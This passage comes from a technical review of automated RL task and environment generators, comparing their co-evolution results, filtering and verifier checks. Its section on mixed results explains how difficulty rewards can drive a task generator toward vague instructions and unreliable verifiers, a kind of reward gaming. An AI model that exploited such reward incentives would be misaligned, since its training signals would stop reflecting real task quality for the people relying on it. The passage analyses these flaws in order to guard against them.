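| Both | 57.3% | 84.8% |

Pandya and colleagues present this as evidence for targeting, but practice with filters helped on unfamiliar date pickers nearly as much as practice with date pickers did. Most of the improvement on new designs seems to come from practice with fiddly controls in general. Targeting made more difference on familiar date pickers, where scores were 82.6% after date-picker training and 73.1% after filter training.

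**Co-evolution.** After one round of repairs to the lodging site, a model trained on its tasks scored 38.5%, compared with 16.2% for a model trained on the earlier version. The team tested each model on the version of the site it was trained on, so part of the rise may come from a test with fewer broken tasks. The base model scored 20.5% on what appears to be the repaired version, more than the earlier trained model scored on the old one. The team argues that the effects of repairing the environment and the verifier can't be separated, because each repair makes new tasks possible. But they could have tested the earlier model on the repaired site to show how much of the gain came from better training.

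The team also used five of the environments for RL, keeping only the 353 tasks that the starting model passed in one, two or three of four attempts. The model's score on 125 other tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. They applied this filter only once, before training, so as with any calibrated set, the tasks can stop matching the model's ability as it learns.

### When mixed results come from a flaw

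A 50% pass rate can mean that the learner has partly mastered a task or that passing depends on chance. Suppose the October-flights instruction leaves out the unit, and a solver that always finds the right flights answers in minutes half the time and in hours otherwise. Only the answers in minutes pass, so the pass rate is 50%. Tool-R0 and SynCo would both give this task the highest difficulty reward, and RL would then train the solver to guess the unit. If the instruction named the unit and the solver always passed, the difficulty reward would be 0.11 in Tool-R0 and 0 in SynCo.

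A reward for uncertain outcomes can therefore push a generator towards vague instructions and unreliable verifiers. The pressure is weaker in Envs-FORGE and Echoverse, which use pass rates to select tasks or rewrites but don't train the generator on those rates. Selection can still favour flawed tasks. If a seed's verifier passed or failed attempts at random with equal probability, Envs-FORGE would treat the seed as well calibrated and try to preserve its difficulty. Echoverse's filter for RL would keep such a task 87.5% of the time if no other check had removed it.

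The systems differ in how well they guard against this:

| System | Relevant checks | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Envs-FORGE | The prompt forbids hidden test requirements, and the reference solution must pass | An instruction that only its author can interpret |
| Tool-R0 | Values in the answer must appear in the request; the solver rates how well the two fit; a later filter keeps tasks where the solver agrees with the key | Misreadings that the generator and solver share |
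| PROPEL, mathematics | Two other models must give the same answer in all four attempts before a problem counts | Errors that both models make |
| PROPEL, programs | The generated program runs and supplies the answers | Examples that fit several different programs |
| PROPEL, bugs | The team excluded repositories with known flaky tests, and each bug must make a passing test fail | Tests that reject a valid repair |
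| SynCo | Rules check the problem and its solution, and independent solutions must support the answer | Errors that the independent solutions share |
| Echoverse | An agent with access to the code and database checks feasibility, and failures lead to a review of the verifier | A vague goal that is still feasible |

Envs-FORGE has the least protection against ambiguity, because a new task can enter training without anyone having solved it from its instruction alone. PROPEL's four-answer rule for mathematics is the most direct test, but it applies when the team labels and evaluates problems, not to each problem the generator writes during RL. SynCo deducts 0.5 points from the generator for each rejected problem, which counters the incentive to write ambiguous problems while the generator is learning. Tool-R0's agreement filter runs too late to do this, after the generator's training for the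 round has ended.

Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that, in rare cases, their smaller models produced poor tasks that passed every check. They also list ambiguity among the properties that still lack a reliable automatic measure, so a rising difficulty reward could mean that the generator is writing either better tasks or vaguer ones.

Comparing two agents, as PAIRED does, is a partial remedy. If a verifier's verdicts are random, a strong solver and a weak one will pass about equally often over enough attempts, so a reward based on the gap between their pass rates would be close to zero. The comparison wouldn't catch every vague instruction, because the stronger solver may be better at guessing what the generator meant.
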